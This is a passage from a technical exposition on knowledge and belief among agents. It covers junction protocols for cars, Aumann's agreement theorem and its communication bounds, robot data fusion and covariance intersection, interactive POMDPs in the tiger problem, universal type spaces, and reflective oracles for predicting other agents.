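West can go even though its own broadcast failed, because it only needs to know about East. South has to wait because West might be going straight on. South would also have to wait if the west lane were empty, because it hears nothing whether the lane is empty or the transmitter has failed. If transmitters could never fail, South could infer from silence that the lane was empty. The possibility of failure can therefore delay a car even in a run where nothing fails. The delay is short if the priority moves on by one lane each round, because South then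 comes first two rounds later and can go whatever it hears.

A car can sometimes know what any car in a silent lane would do, even without knowing whether one is there. Suppose the order is South, East, West. South announces a left turn, nobody hears from the east lane, and West wants to turn right. Any car in the east lane has heard South and will wait, because both of its possible moves conflict with South's left turn. West can therefore go.

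The same reasoning works without any messages. If all radios are switched off but the cars still share a clock, the protocol becomes a kind of traffic light:

| Lane with priority | Cars that can go |
|---|---|
| East | East in either direction, South turning right |
| West | West in either direction, East straight on |
| South | South in either direction, West turning right |

When East has priority, for instance, South can turn right even if there is a car in the west lane, because that car cannot rule out that East is turning left and so will wait.

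### Unnecessary waiting

When West's broadcast was lost, South waited although it could have gone safely. Alpturer and colleagues call this unnecessary waiting, which occurs when a car at the front stays put although its move is compatible with those of all the cars that go in that round. Ideally a protocol would never cause unnecessary waiting, but this is impossible if the cars don't have enough information. For example, if two lanes merge into one and the cars have a clock but no radios, the lanes have to take turns even when one is empty.

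A fairer standard is optimality, in the same sense as for eventual agreement. A protocol is optimal if no other protocol that uses the same information lets every car go at least as early in every run, and some car go earlier in some run. Every protocol without unnecessary waiting is optimal.

The converse is false, even if the cars share all their information and nothing fails. Suppose a protocol makes a lone car wait two rounds for no reason. Just before it leaves, two cars with conflicting moves arrive. The protocol lets one of them go first if the lone car is still there, and the other if it is not. If the protocol instead sent the lone car off at once, the new arrivals could not tell whether it had ever been there, so the same one would have to go first in both cases. In one of those cases, a car would go later than under the original protocol. The original therefore counts as optimal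 despite the unnecessary wait.

*Lexicographic optimality* avoids this by comparing two protocols only in the first round where they differ. One protocol is better if, in every run where they differ, it sends all the cars the other sends in that first round and at least one more. By this standard, sending the lone car off at once is an improvement, whatever happens afterward.

A protocol without unnecessary waiting is always lexicographically optimal. If nothing fails, the converse holds when the cars share all their information, and also when the cars at the front announce their moves and the protocol depends only on those cars. Lexicographic optimality is achievable even where some unnecessary waiting is unavoidable. The program for going against the light achieves it whenever the cars know the round, the light's phase and the priority order. The clock-only protocol is lexicographically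 optimal among protocols without messages.

Lexicographic optimality does not require getting the most cars through. Suppose South has priority and wants to turn left, while East and West both want to go straight on. South goes alone, although East and West could have gone together. Neither set of cars contains the other, so sending two cars instead of one is not an improvement by this standard.

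### Cars that cannot hear

The protocol without a light relies on all the cars at the front receiving the same broadcasts. Alpturer and colleagues believe that their techniques also work if receivers fail, but this protocol would need changes. Suppose the order is South, East, West. South announces a right turn and East a left turn, which are compatible, so both go. West wants to turn right, but its receiver has failed. It has to allow for South turning either way, and concludes that any car in the east lane would wait because South might turn left. West therefore goes, and collides with East at the entrance to the side road.

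Older cars have no radio, so they can neither send nor receive messages. Alpturer and colleagues handle them by keeping a policy that every driver can follow, such as a traffic light. Older cars obey the light, and cars with radios go against it only if they know that this is safe. As with a failed transmitter, a lane that sends no messages may still contain a car that will go if the light permits it. In phase 1, if West has announced a right turn and no message comes from the east lane, South can turn right but not left, because an older car in the east lane may be coming straight on. Human drivers have to see which phase it is, so a junction with mixed traffic would presumably keep its lights.

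Another solution is to have a roadside unit report on the silent cars. *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train cars to make crossing decisions, and its roadside unit observes human-driven vehicles and broadcasts what they are doing. These broadcasts can also arrive late or get lost.

### Knowledge from sensors

A car with a camera could see for itself that a lane is empty. The knowledge-based program would stay the same, but its implementation would change because the camera's readings would be part of the car's local state. What an agent can learn from a reading depends on how inaccurate the reading can be.

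Huang and van der Meyden illustrate this with two robots on a track with positions 0 to 10. Robot A starts at 0 and moves right, and robot B starts at 10 and moves left. Each attempt to move takes a robot one step or leaves it where it is. Each robot has a sensor for its own position and cannot detect the other. A keeps moving until it knows that it has reached at least position 2, then halts for good. B keeps moving as long as it knows that A will never reach the position B is about to enter. If the robots act only on their current readings, the same two programs lead to different behaviour:

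| Sensor error | A halts at | B halts at |
|---|---|---|
| None | reading 2, which is position 2 | reading 3, which is position 3 |
| At most 1 | its first reading of 3 or more, at position 2, 3 or 4 | its first reading of 6 or less, at position 5, 6 or 7 |

With the less accurate sensor, a reading of 2 could mean that A is only at position 1, so A has to continue. It may then get as far as position 4 before its sensor shows 3. B has to allow for this and for its own sensor's error, so the robots may end up five positions apart instead of one.

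B knows how far A can get only because the model limits the error of A's sensor. Without a working sensor, A would never halt and might run into B even if B stood still.

A designer could also have A halt only at a reading of 4 or more. A would still stop in the right area, but this rule would not implement the program, because A would sometimes keep moving after a reading of 3, when it already knew it had arrived.

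## Two observers exchanging probability estimates

The two robots on the track could rely on a fixed limit to each sensor's error. Most sensors have no such limit, and large errors are only less likely than small ones. Agents that use these sensors have to work with probabilities, and they will usually arrive at different estimates if they have observed different things. They can try to resolve the difference by exchanging estimates.

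Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start from the same probabilities (a common prior), and their current probabilities for an event (their posteriors) are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if the two people observed completely different things and neither knows what the other observed.

In the proof, each observer's information divides the possible states into cells of states that the observer cannot tell apart. Let S be the set of all states reachable from the actual one, as in the graph of points. Anything that is common knowledge holds in every state in S, and S is both a union of A's cells and a union of B's cells.

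1. A's posterior is common knowledge, so it is the same number in each of A's cells in S.
2. The probability of the event given S is a weighted average of A's posteriors in those cells. Since they are all the same number, the average is that number too.
3. The same argument applies to B. Both posteriors therefore equal the probability of the event given S.

With different priors, step 3 would fail, because A and B could disagree about the probability of the event given S.

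### How repeating an estimate can be informative

Suppose there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. A's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}, and B's are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. Both observers estimate the probability of the event {3,4}, and the actual state is 1. A therefore gives a probability of 1/3, and B gives 1/2.

A and B each already know the other's estimate. A's estimate would be 1/3 in any of the four states that B considers possible, and B's would be 1/2 in any of the three states that A considers possible. They can still disagree because the estimates are not common knowledge. B cannot rule out state 4. In state 4, A could not rule out state 5, where B's estimate would be zero. Aumann gives a similar example with four states.

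Now they take turns announcing their estimates:

| Announcement | States it rules out | What the speaker would have announced there |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| B: 1/2 | 5, 6 | 0, because A's announcement would have left B with only 5 and 6 |
| A: 1/3 | 4 | 1, because B's announcement would have left A with only 4 |
| B: 1/3 | none | |

A announces "1/3" twice, but only the second announcement changes B's estimate. The first makes it common knowledge that the state is not 7, 8 or 9. B's answer is then informative, which in turn makes A's repetition informative. The muddy children's repeated "no" works the same way.

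In *We can't disagree forever* (1982), the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved that this process always ends in agreement if the number of states is finite, but it can take a long time. For any number n, there is a case in which the two observers each repeat the same estimate n times, disagreeing throughout, and then suddenly agree.

In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) show that almost any finite list of estimates could come from two rational observers with a common prior. The only restriction is that when one announces 0 or 1, the other has to agree at once. In one of their examples, the observers say 1/4 four times in a row, as if they had agreed, and then both say 3/4. So to show that either agent is reasoning badly, one would need to know what they could have observed as well as their estimates.

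### Agreement without pooling

In the example with nine states, A and B end up with the estimate they would get by pooling their information, since together they know only that the state is 1, 2 or 3. This does not always happen. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes two people who each roll a fair die in private and want to know whether they rolled the same number. Both say 1/6, whatever they rolled, so they agree from the start and could repeat "1/6" forever without learning anything. If one said "I rolled a six", the other would know the answer.

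Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare, in the sense that they depend on exact coincidences among the probabilities. Suppose both dice are slightly unfair, and land on the numbers 1 to 6 with probabilities of 16.4%, 16.5%, 16.6%, 16.7%, 16.8% and 17%. Someone who rolls a six now says "17%", which reveals the roll because no other number leads to that estimate. This only works if the messages are exact. If the speakers round to the nearest whole percentage, five of the six numbers lead to the same message.

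*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) shows that two observers who nearly agree are also close to the pooled estimate if each one's information is worth less to someone who already has the other's. The fair dice are the opposite case, because one roll is worthless without the other.

### How many messages it takes

Perhaps people disagree simply because reaching agreement would take too long. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, started from this conjecture and found that it was mostly wrong. Two observers with a common prior need at most

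1/(δε²)

messages for their estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. To get within 0.1 with probability 90%, they need at most 1,000 messages. To get within 1/4 with probability 3/4, they need at most 64. The amount that each observer knows makes no difference.

The proof uses the average square of an observer's estimate over all states. This average rises as the observer learns more, because the estimates spread out toward 0 and 1. Suppose A announces an estimate, and B's updated estimate still differs from it by more than ε with probability at least δ. Then the average square of B's new estimate exceeds that of A's by more than δε². The same applies to A's next estimate after B replies. Since the average square can't exceed 1, at most 1/(δε²) such steps can occur.

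The messages can also be as short as two bits each. A and B can both work out what a third person, Charlie, would estimate if he had the same prior and heard the whole conversation but had observed nothing. Each then only has to say whether their own estimate is well above Charlie's, well below it or close to it. With this change, Aaronson's bound on the number of messages grows only by a constant factor, although the factor in his proof is large (3,072).

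The probability 1 − δ is calculated from the common prior, so if that prior is badly wrong about the world, the observers may expect to agree soon but fail to. The messages can also be hard to compute. Aaronson shows how agents with limited computing power could imitate perfect reasoners, but the time needed grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he admits is impractical.

These ideal observers are also very unlike people. Suppose Bob says there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that the chance is 90%. She should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, because her estimate already takes his into account and his next one will take hers into account.

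### Without a common prior

Aaronson concludes that the length of the conversation is not the main obstacle to agreement, so the common prior is the obvious assumption to question. The economist John Harsanyi defended it by arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might be evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree "heartily". But he did not find the evidence conclusive, because such people may also suspect each other of systematic errors. Aaronson asks what could justify preferring your own prior to someone else's, when for all you know the two priors were switched at birth.

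Even a common prior is not quite enough. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that Aumann's proof also relies on assumptions missing from his statement of the theorem. For instance, it must be common knowledge between the two people what their common prior is and that both update it in the standard way.

A designer can give two robots the same prior, but not a robot and its user. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, therefore asked how much people and AI systems would have to communicate to agree on what the systems should aim for. In the later version, Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, N agents have to agree on M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. They start with different priors, and for each objective they have to agree within ε on how good the outcome is. D is the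 largest number of possible states for any objective. Leaving out constant factors, the agents can agree after

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. They first talk until their posteriors are compatible with some common prior, and then use Aaronson's method.

The formula includes D because the agents start without a common prior. As long as the agents disagree, some agent learns something within about N messages, which splits one of that agent's cells. N agents can split their cells about ND times in total, so this stage can take N²D messages for each objective. Aaronson's bound has no such term. If a state consists of 30 yes-or-no facts, D is about a billion. Nayebi also proves that agents that build a common prior in this way cannot avoid this dependence on D if each bit they send can change the odds only by a limited factor.

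Nayebi proves that some sets of objectives require at least about MN² log(1/ε) bits whatever method the agents use, and concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should agree on a short list instead. A reader of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary of this work, objected that some bits are much easier to obtain than others, since a language model's training data may contain 10¹⁵ of them. Nayebi had argued that the bound applies wherever the bits come from, training included. That is true, but the objection has some force, because with a thousand agents, a thousand objectives and an ε of 1%, the bound is only about seven billion bits, again ignoring constant factors. The bound therefore supports the claim of intractability only when there are vastly more agents or objectives.

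Agents that only need to choose an action can discuss it directly. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), they tell each other which action they expect to be best until they agree. This doesn't always save work, because it can take arbitrarily many bits even in games with low communication complexity, where a better-designed exchange could be short.

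### Two robots that count the same evidence twice

An estimate alone does not show how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people toss a coin and initially consider every bias equally likely. One of them says that the next toss will be heads with probability 2/3. This is the right estimate after a single head, and also after three heads and a tail.

Robots usually solve this problem by sending a variance with each estimate, which is the average squared error they expect. Suppose robots A and B are tracking the same object along a line. If their errors are independent, they can combine their estimates by adding the inverses of the variances:

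1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

The two observers combine their estimates by weighting each one by its inverse variance. If both variances are 4, the combined variance P satisfies 1/P = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so P is 2. Engineers call this step fusion. In decentralized data fusion, every robot fuses estimates itself and passes the results on, so the system has no central computer whose failure would stop everything, and robots can join or leave.

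Even with the variance, an observer can't tell whether two estimates rest on the same observations. The LessWrong review gives an example. A coin favours either heads or tails, with equal probability, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone tosses it twice, and Abigail and Benjamin each see one toss, chosen at random. Both see heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. If Abigail tells Benjamin her estimate and he doesn't know whether they saw the same toss, he should become about 94% sure. He should be about 99% sure if he knows they saw different tosses, and stay at 90% if he knows they saw the same one.

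Benjamin allows for the possibility that Abigail's evidence is also his own. A robot that simply applies the fusion formula does not. Suppose A sends its estimate to B, B fuses it with its own and sends back the result, and they continue like this without looking at the object again:

| Message | Robot that updates | Variance it calculates | Actual variance of its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | B | 2 | 2 |
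| B to A | A | 1.33 | 2.22 |
| A to B | B | 0.80 | 2.08 |
| B to A | A | 0.50 | 2.13 |

B's first result is correct, but it already includes A's estimate, so when A treats it as new evidence, A counts its own measurement twice. After ten messages, the calculated variance is 0.028, but the actual variance is still about 2.1, so the typical error is nearly nine times what the robot believes. The robot would also learn almost nothing from measuring the object again. A new measurement with variance 4 would get less than 1% of the weight, when it should get about a third.

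Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, in *Decentralized Data Fusion*, call this problem "data incest".

### Keeping track of the evidence

The robots can avoid double counting if they track where their information came from. They can exchange individual measurements, each with a label, and ignore any label they have seen before. Alternatively, A can record what it sent and subtract it from what comes back. B's result has an inverse variance of 1/2, of which 1/4 came from A. Only the other 1/4 is new, and adding it to A's own 1/4 gives 1/2, so A gets the correct variance of 2.

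A can also combine the estimates correctly if it knows the covariance of the two errors, which measures how much they vary together. Here the covariance is 2, and the optimal formula gives all the weight to B's result and none to A's old estimate.

With more robots, it becomes difficult to track which measurements each estimate already includes. Suppose A sends its estimate to both B and C, and C fuses it with its own and sends the result to B. B has never received anything from C before, so it has nothing to subtract, but A's measurement has now reached it twice. Labels would reveal this, but the robots would have to store and send more and more of them. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) describes networks of vehicles, pedestrians and ground stations in which keeping track of who measured what quickly becomes impossible.

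### Covariance intersection

In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a way to fuse estimates without knowing how their errors are related. Covariance intersection changes the fusion formula by giving the two estimates weights that add up to one:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

The robot chooses the ω between 0 and 1 that makes P smallest. As long as the two original variances are not too small, P is not too small either, however the errors are related. Forsling and colleagues call an estimate with this property conservative.

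When A receives B's result, which has variance 2, the best choice is to give it all the weight. A's variance becomes 2 and stays there however many more messages they exchange. But if B had also used covariance intersection at the start, its variance would have stayed at 4, because every choice of ω gives P = 4 when P₁ = P₂ = 4. The two measurements were independent, so combining them could have halved the variance, but covariance intersection has to allow for the possibility that they were the same measurement.

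For a single number, covariance intersection never does better than choosing the more accurate of the two estimates. It is more useful in two or three dimensions, where P₁ and P₂ are matrices and the robots may be uncertain in different directions. Suppose A's estimate of the object's position has a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, while B's has 9 and 1. Covariance intersection gives 1.8 in both directions. Ordinary fusion would give 0.9 if the errors were independent, so the more cautious method doubles the variance, but its result is still much better overall than either robot's estimate alone. Forsling and colleagues list uses of the method in locating teams and swarms of robots, building maps and tracking cars.

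Some of this caution is unavoidable. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the best possible guarantee for two estimates when nothing is known about how their errors are related. It may be possible to do better with three or more estimates, or when the designer knows something about where the correlation comes from. In *Decentralized Data Fusion with Inverse Covariance Intersection*, Noack, Sijs and colleagues (2017) developed a variant for estimates whose errors are related because they share some unknown information, as the robots' estimates do after their first exchange.

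## Beliefs about another agent's beliefs in the tiger problem

The robots that exchanged estimates only had to work out where an object was. An agent that has to predict what another agent will do must also estimate what the other believes. The tiger problem, a standard test case for planning under uncertainty, is small enough to show how to calculate that estimate.

### One agent

Ann stands in front of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. On each move she can open a door or listen. She gains 10 points for finding the prize, and loses 100 for meeting the tiger and 1 for listening. When she listens, she hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After she opens a door, the game puts the tiger behind a random door and continues.

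This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent cannot see the state of the world, so it keeps a probability distribution over the possible states and updates it after every action and observation. Ann's distribution is a single number, the probability p that the tiger is on the left. It starts at one half. A growl from the left raises it to

0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85,

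and a second one raises it to

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97.

A growl from the right would instead have brought it back to one half, so only the lead of one side over the other matters. Opening the right door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) points on average:

| Lead of growls from the left | p | Average result of opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
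| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

On her last move, Ann should open a door only if her expected reward is better than the −1 for listening, which requires p to be above 0.9. So she listens after one growl and opens after two. She should do the same in a long game. Waiting for a lead of three growls is safer but delays the next prize, so it earns about 0.98 points per move on average, compared with 1.08 for a lead of two.

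### Two agents

Now Bob plays at the same doors, hearing his own growls and scoring his own points. His moves do not affect Ann's score directly. But if he opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, and Ann's earlier belief about where it is becomes out of date. She can hear, with 90% accuracy, whether he opened the left door, the right door or neither.

Bob's moves depend on what he has heard, which Ann would ignore if she treated him as noise and assumed, for example, that he opens each door 10% of the time. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) therefore includes a model of the other agent in the state. In its interactive POMDP, Ann has a probability distribution over pairs of a tiger position and a model of Bob. A model may be a simple rule, such as "Bob moves at random", or it may consist of Bob's beliefs, abilities and rewards,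 from which Ann can work out his best move. Ann cannot observe Bob's model or change it directly, so she can influence his beliefs only through what he observes.

Suppose Ann knows everything about Bob except what he hears, and both start with no idea where the tiger is. Ann listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. She updates in four steps:

1. She solves Bob's decision problem for him. With p at one half, he listens.
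2. She works out what happens to the tiger. Nobody opened a door, so it stays where it was.
3. She works out what Bob may have heard and how he would update. If the tiger is on the left, there is an 85% chance that his p is now 0.85 and a 15% chance that it is 0.15. If the tiger is on the right, these chances are reversed.
4. She multiplies the probability of each combination by the probability of what she heard herself, and rescales.

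| Tiger | Bob's p | Ann's probability after step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Ann is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and 74.5% sure that Bob also thinks it is probably there. Hearing no creak did not change her beliefs, because she already knew that Bob would listen.

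Both listen again, and Ann hears a second growl from the left. The probability that Bob's two growls came from the same side is 0.745. If Ann knows that he opens a door at a lead of two, she has to expect him to do so on the next move. Suppose she has two moves left. If she were alone, she would do slightly better to listen a third time and then decide (6.6 points on average) than to open the door now and listen on the last move (5.7 points). With Bob there, listening first is worth at most 0.2 points, because the tiger will probably have moved. Ann should therefore open the door now, and she can only work this out by keeping track of Bob's beliefs.

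Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared their method, the interactive POMDP, with treating the other agent as noise. With one move left, the two methods did equally well. With two, the interactive POMDP did better because it took into account that the other agent would have fewer moves left. With three, it also benefited from tracking the other agent's beliefs. In one case it gave a 96.6% probability that the other agent would listen, while the noise model always gave 80%.

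### Where the nesting stops

Bob has no model of Ann in this calculation and treats her actions as noise. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi end the nesting of beliefs here, at level 0. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models, a level-2 agent also considers level-1 models, and so on.

If an agent considers M models at each level, planning at level l requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, that is about 10 at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Even one POMDP can be very hard to solve. With a fixed number of moves, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which probably rules out any fast general algorithm, and with unlimited moves it is undecidable.

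*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) lists three difficulties: the number of possible beliefs is enormous, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of moves, and nesting makes both problems worse. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz reduce the first difficulty by keeping a random sample of the possibilities at each level of nesting instead of the whole distribution, but this does not reduce the number of plans.

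Cutting off the nesting of beliefs at any level also means that an agent can never correctly model another agent at its own level. If Ann and Bob are both level-1 agents, each wrongly models the other as a level-0 agent.

### Closing the regress with types

The economist John Harsanyi found a way to describe endlessly nested beliefs without cutting them off at a fixed level. In his approach, published from 1967 onward, each agent has a set of possible types, and each type has a probability distribution over the states of the world and *the other agent's types*.

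After one growl each, Ann has two types, "heard left" and "heard right", and so does Bob. The last column of the table above is the distribution for Ann's type "heard left", if we read a p of 0.85 as Bob's type "heard left" and 0.15 as "heard right". The other three types have similar distributions. Together, the four distributions determine beliefs at every depth. For example, Ann is 74.5% sure that Bob heard left. If he did, he is 74.5% sure that she did, and otherwise he is 25.5% sure. Her average estimate of the probability he gives to her having heard left is therefore

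0.745 × 0.745 + 0.255 × 0.255 ≈ 0.62.

We could continue to any depth with the same four distributions.

This works only if Ann and Bob both assume there are no other types. If Ann suspects that Bob is slightly deaf, the modeller has to add types for that, and more if Bob suspects that she suspects it. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a universal type space, which contains all such hierarchies of beliefs.

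*Data as Commodity* (2025) describes the construction level by level. A first-order belief is a distribution over the states of the world. A second-order belief is a joint distribution over those states and the other agent's first-order beliefs, and so on. The levels have to be coherent. If Ann's first-order belief gives the left side 85%, her second-order belief must give it 85% in total too, and she must be certain that Bob's beliefs are also coherent. In the limit, with S for the states of the world, the sets of types satisfy

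T_Ann = all probability distributions over S × T_Bob

T_Bob = all probability distributions over S × T_Ann

Like the equation for common knowledge, these definitions refer to themselves, because every type is a distribution over the other agent's types, and every such distribution is a type. The 2008 paper *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type* defines the universal space as a type space into which every other type space fits in exactly one way. No program can work with the whole space, since even the second level consists of distributions over a continuum, as *Data as Commodity* points out.

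### Beliefs that no model can include

In 2006 Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler proved what looks like the opposite, that no model of two agents' beliefs can be complete. Their theorem comes from a puzzle, which *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016) states as follows:

*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

An agent's assumption here is its strongest belief, the one that implies all its others. If Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes is true, so she should believe that he is right. If she does not believe that his assumption is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes is false, so she should believe that he is wrong.

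These definitions for the theorem follow *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010). Ann and Bob each have a set of possible states of mind. In each state, an agent considers some of the other agent's states possible and rules out the rest. A state *assumes* a set if the set contains exactly the states the agent considers possible in that state. A model is complete for a language if, for every set of one agent's states that the language can define, the other agent has a state that assumes that set.

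Let D be the set of Ann's states that are ruled out by every state of Bob's that they consider possible. An ordinary logical language that can express "considers possible" can define D. If the model is complete, then:

1. Some state of Bob's assumes D.
2. Some state of Ann's, x, assumes the set of all Bob's states that assume D.
3. Each of those states of Bob's considers x possible if and only if x is in D. But by the definition of D, x is in D if and only if all of them rule x out. So x is in D if and only if it is not, which is a contradiction.

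*The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) compares this argument to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves.

The two results are compatible because Brandenburger and Keisler require a state for every definable *set*, while the universal type space has a type for every *probability distribution*. A set always has more subsets than members, so no model could have a separate state for every subset. But in the spaces that Mertens and Zamir used, there are no more probability distributions than points in a continuum, so each distribution can have its own type. The set an agent assumes corresponds here to the smallest closed set to which the agent's distribution gives probability one. A closed set must include its own boundary, but D, the set in step 2, does not have to. The universal type space can therefore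 lack a type that assumes D, so the contradiction does not arise.

Other results fit this explanation. Brandenburger and Keisler found complete models for some more limited languages. In *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces*, Meier (2006) found that, with a looser kind of probability, a universal type space exists when only certain sets need to have probabilities, but not when every subset does.

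### Learning to predict an equal

A type space describes what agents believe, but Ann also needs a way to compute her beliefs and learn from Bob's behaviour. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that agents who play the same game repeatedly learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. They called this small probability a grain of truth. The agents' play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy.

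Ann needs to consider a class of strategies for Bob that includes his best response to his own beliefs, which is hard to guarantee. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever probabilities Ann gives these strategies, her best response is also in the class. This is no longer true if she also considers tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

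Adding the missing best response does not help. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that adding Ann's strategy to the class Bob considers changes his best response. Adding his new best response to the class Ann considers changes hers, and so on. Ann could instead consider every strategy that a computer program can carry out, but then no program can compute her best response. Simulation fails too, because Ann's program would simulate Bob's, which would simulate Ann's, without end.

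### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a way around this problem in *Reflective Oracles* (2015), using an oracle, which in computer science is an imaginary device that a program can consult. Their oracle answers questions of the form "Does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may make random choices and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability that T outputs 1 is above p, and no if the probability that T outputs 0 is above 1 − p. Otherwise it may answer at random.

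The oracle can avoid a contradiction by randomizing. Suppose T queries the oracle about whether T will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered "yes", T would output 0, and if it always answered "no", T would output 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, T outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

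Leike and colleagues consider the class of all strategies that programs with such an oracle can carry out. An agent can compute a weighted average over the whole class with the same oracle. To choose between two actions, it constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of the first action − value of the second + 1) / 2,

where values lie between 0 and 1, and asks whether this is greater than one half. The answer identifies the better action, and if the two are equally good, either answer will do. The agent's best response is therefore in the class, together with every strategy an ordinary program could carry out. Ann can give positive probability to agents exactly as capable as herself.

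In matching pennies, Ann wins if both players show the same side of a coin, and Bob wins if they show different sides. If either player could predict the other's choice with certainty, the loser would want to choose differently. When both players use the oracle to respond optimally to each other, the oracle's only consistent answers are random and lead each player to show heads half the time, which is the Nash equilibrium.

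In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply the missing proof and explain why an earlier impossibility theorem by John Nachbar does not apply. Nachbar's theorem assumes that every random strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart that only takes actions the random strategy takes with reasonably high probability, but the oracle's random answers produce strategies with no such counterpart.

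The players may still fail to reach an equilibrium if they do not know the rules of the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, Ann repeats heads, heads, tails in matching pennies, while Bob always shows heads. Bob loses two times out of three but never tries tails, because his prior gives a high probability to getting nothing ever again if he deviates. With Thompson sampling, an agent picks one hypothesis at random in proportion to its current probability, acts on it for a while and then picks again. Players who do this explore enough to approach an equilibrium even in an unknown game.

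### What the oracle costs

Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approximate a reflective oracle, although no program can compute one. Their algorithm builds tables of answers to the first k questions, checks each table for consistency by running the programs for k steps, and backtracks when it cannot extend a table. Every answer eventually stops changing, but the algorithm cannot detect when this has happened. An agent that stops the algorithm early gets a provisional answer with no guarantee of accuracy.

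The agents must also share an oracle, because more than one reflective oracle exists and they can give different answers where the rules leave a choice. Wyeth and colleagues admit that a shared oracle is hard to justify for independent players, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The regress therefore ends only because the agents already share an oracle, much as Aumann's observers needed a common prior.

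### Agents inside the world they predict

If Bob is predicting Ann, Ann must also predict her own future behaviour. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, does not predict its own actions. It considers every computable environment, favouring simple ones, but treats its actions as inputs from outside the environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version that predicts its actions and observations together. They prove that it can fail to learn a trivial environment in which each reward equals the action just taken. The failure requires a specially chosen sequence of actions, and they do not know whether the agent would produce such a sequence itself.

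A predictor with a reflective oracle does learn such patterns. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) considers a sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before, while the others may follow no computable rule. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that predicts the repeated bits correctly and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the rest. The predictor already considers this hypothesis, because the oracle lets hypotheses use the predictor's forecasts. The hypothesis can therefore outperform the predictor only by a limited total amount, which depends on the length of its description. If the limit is 100 bits, the predictor can give the correct repeated bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, however long the sequence. An agent can thus learn one regularity in another's behaviour without being able to predict everything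 else the other does.

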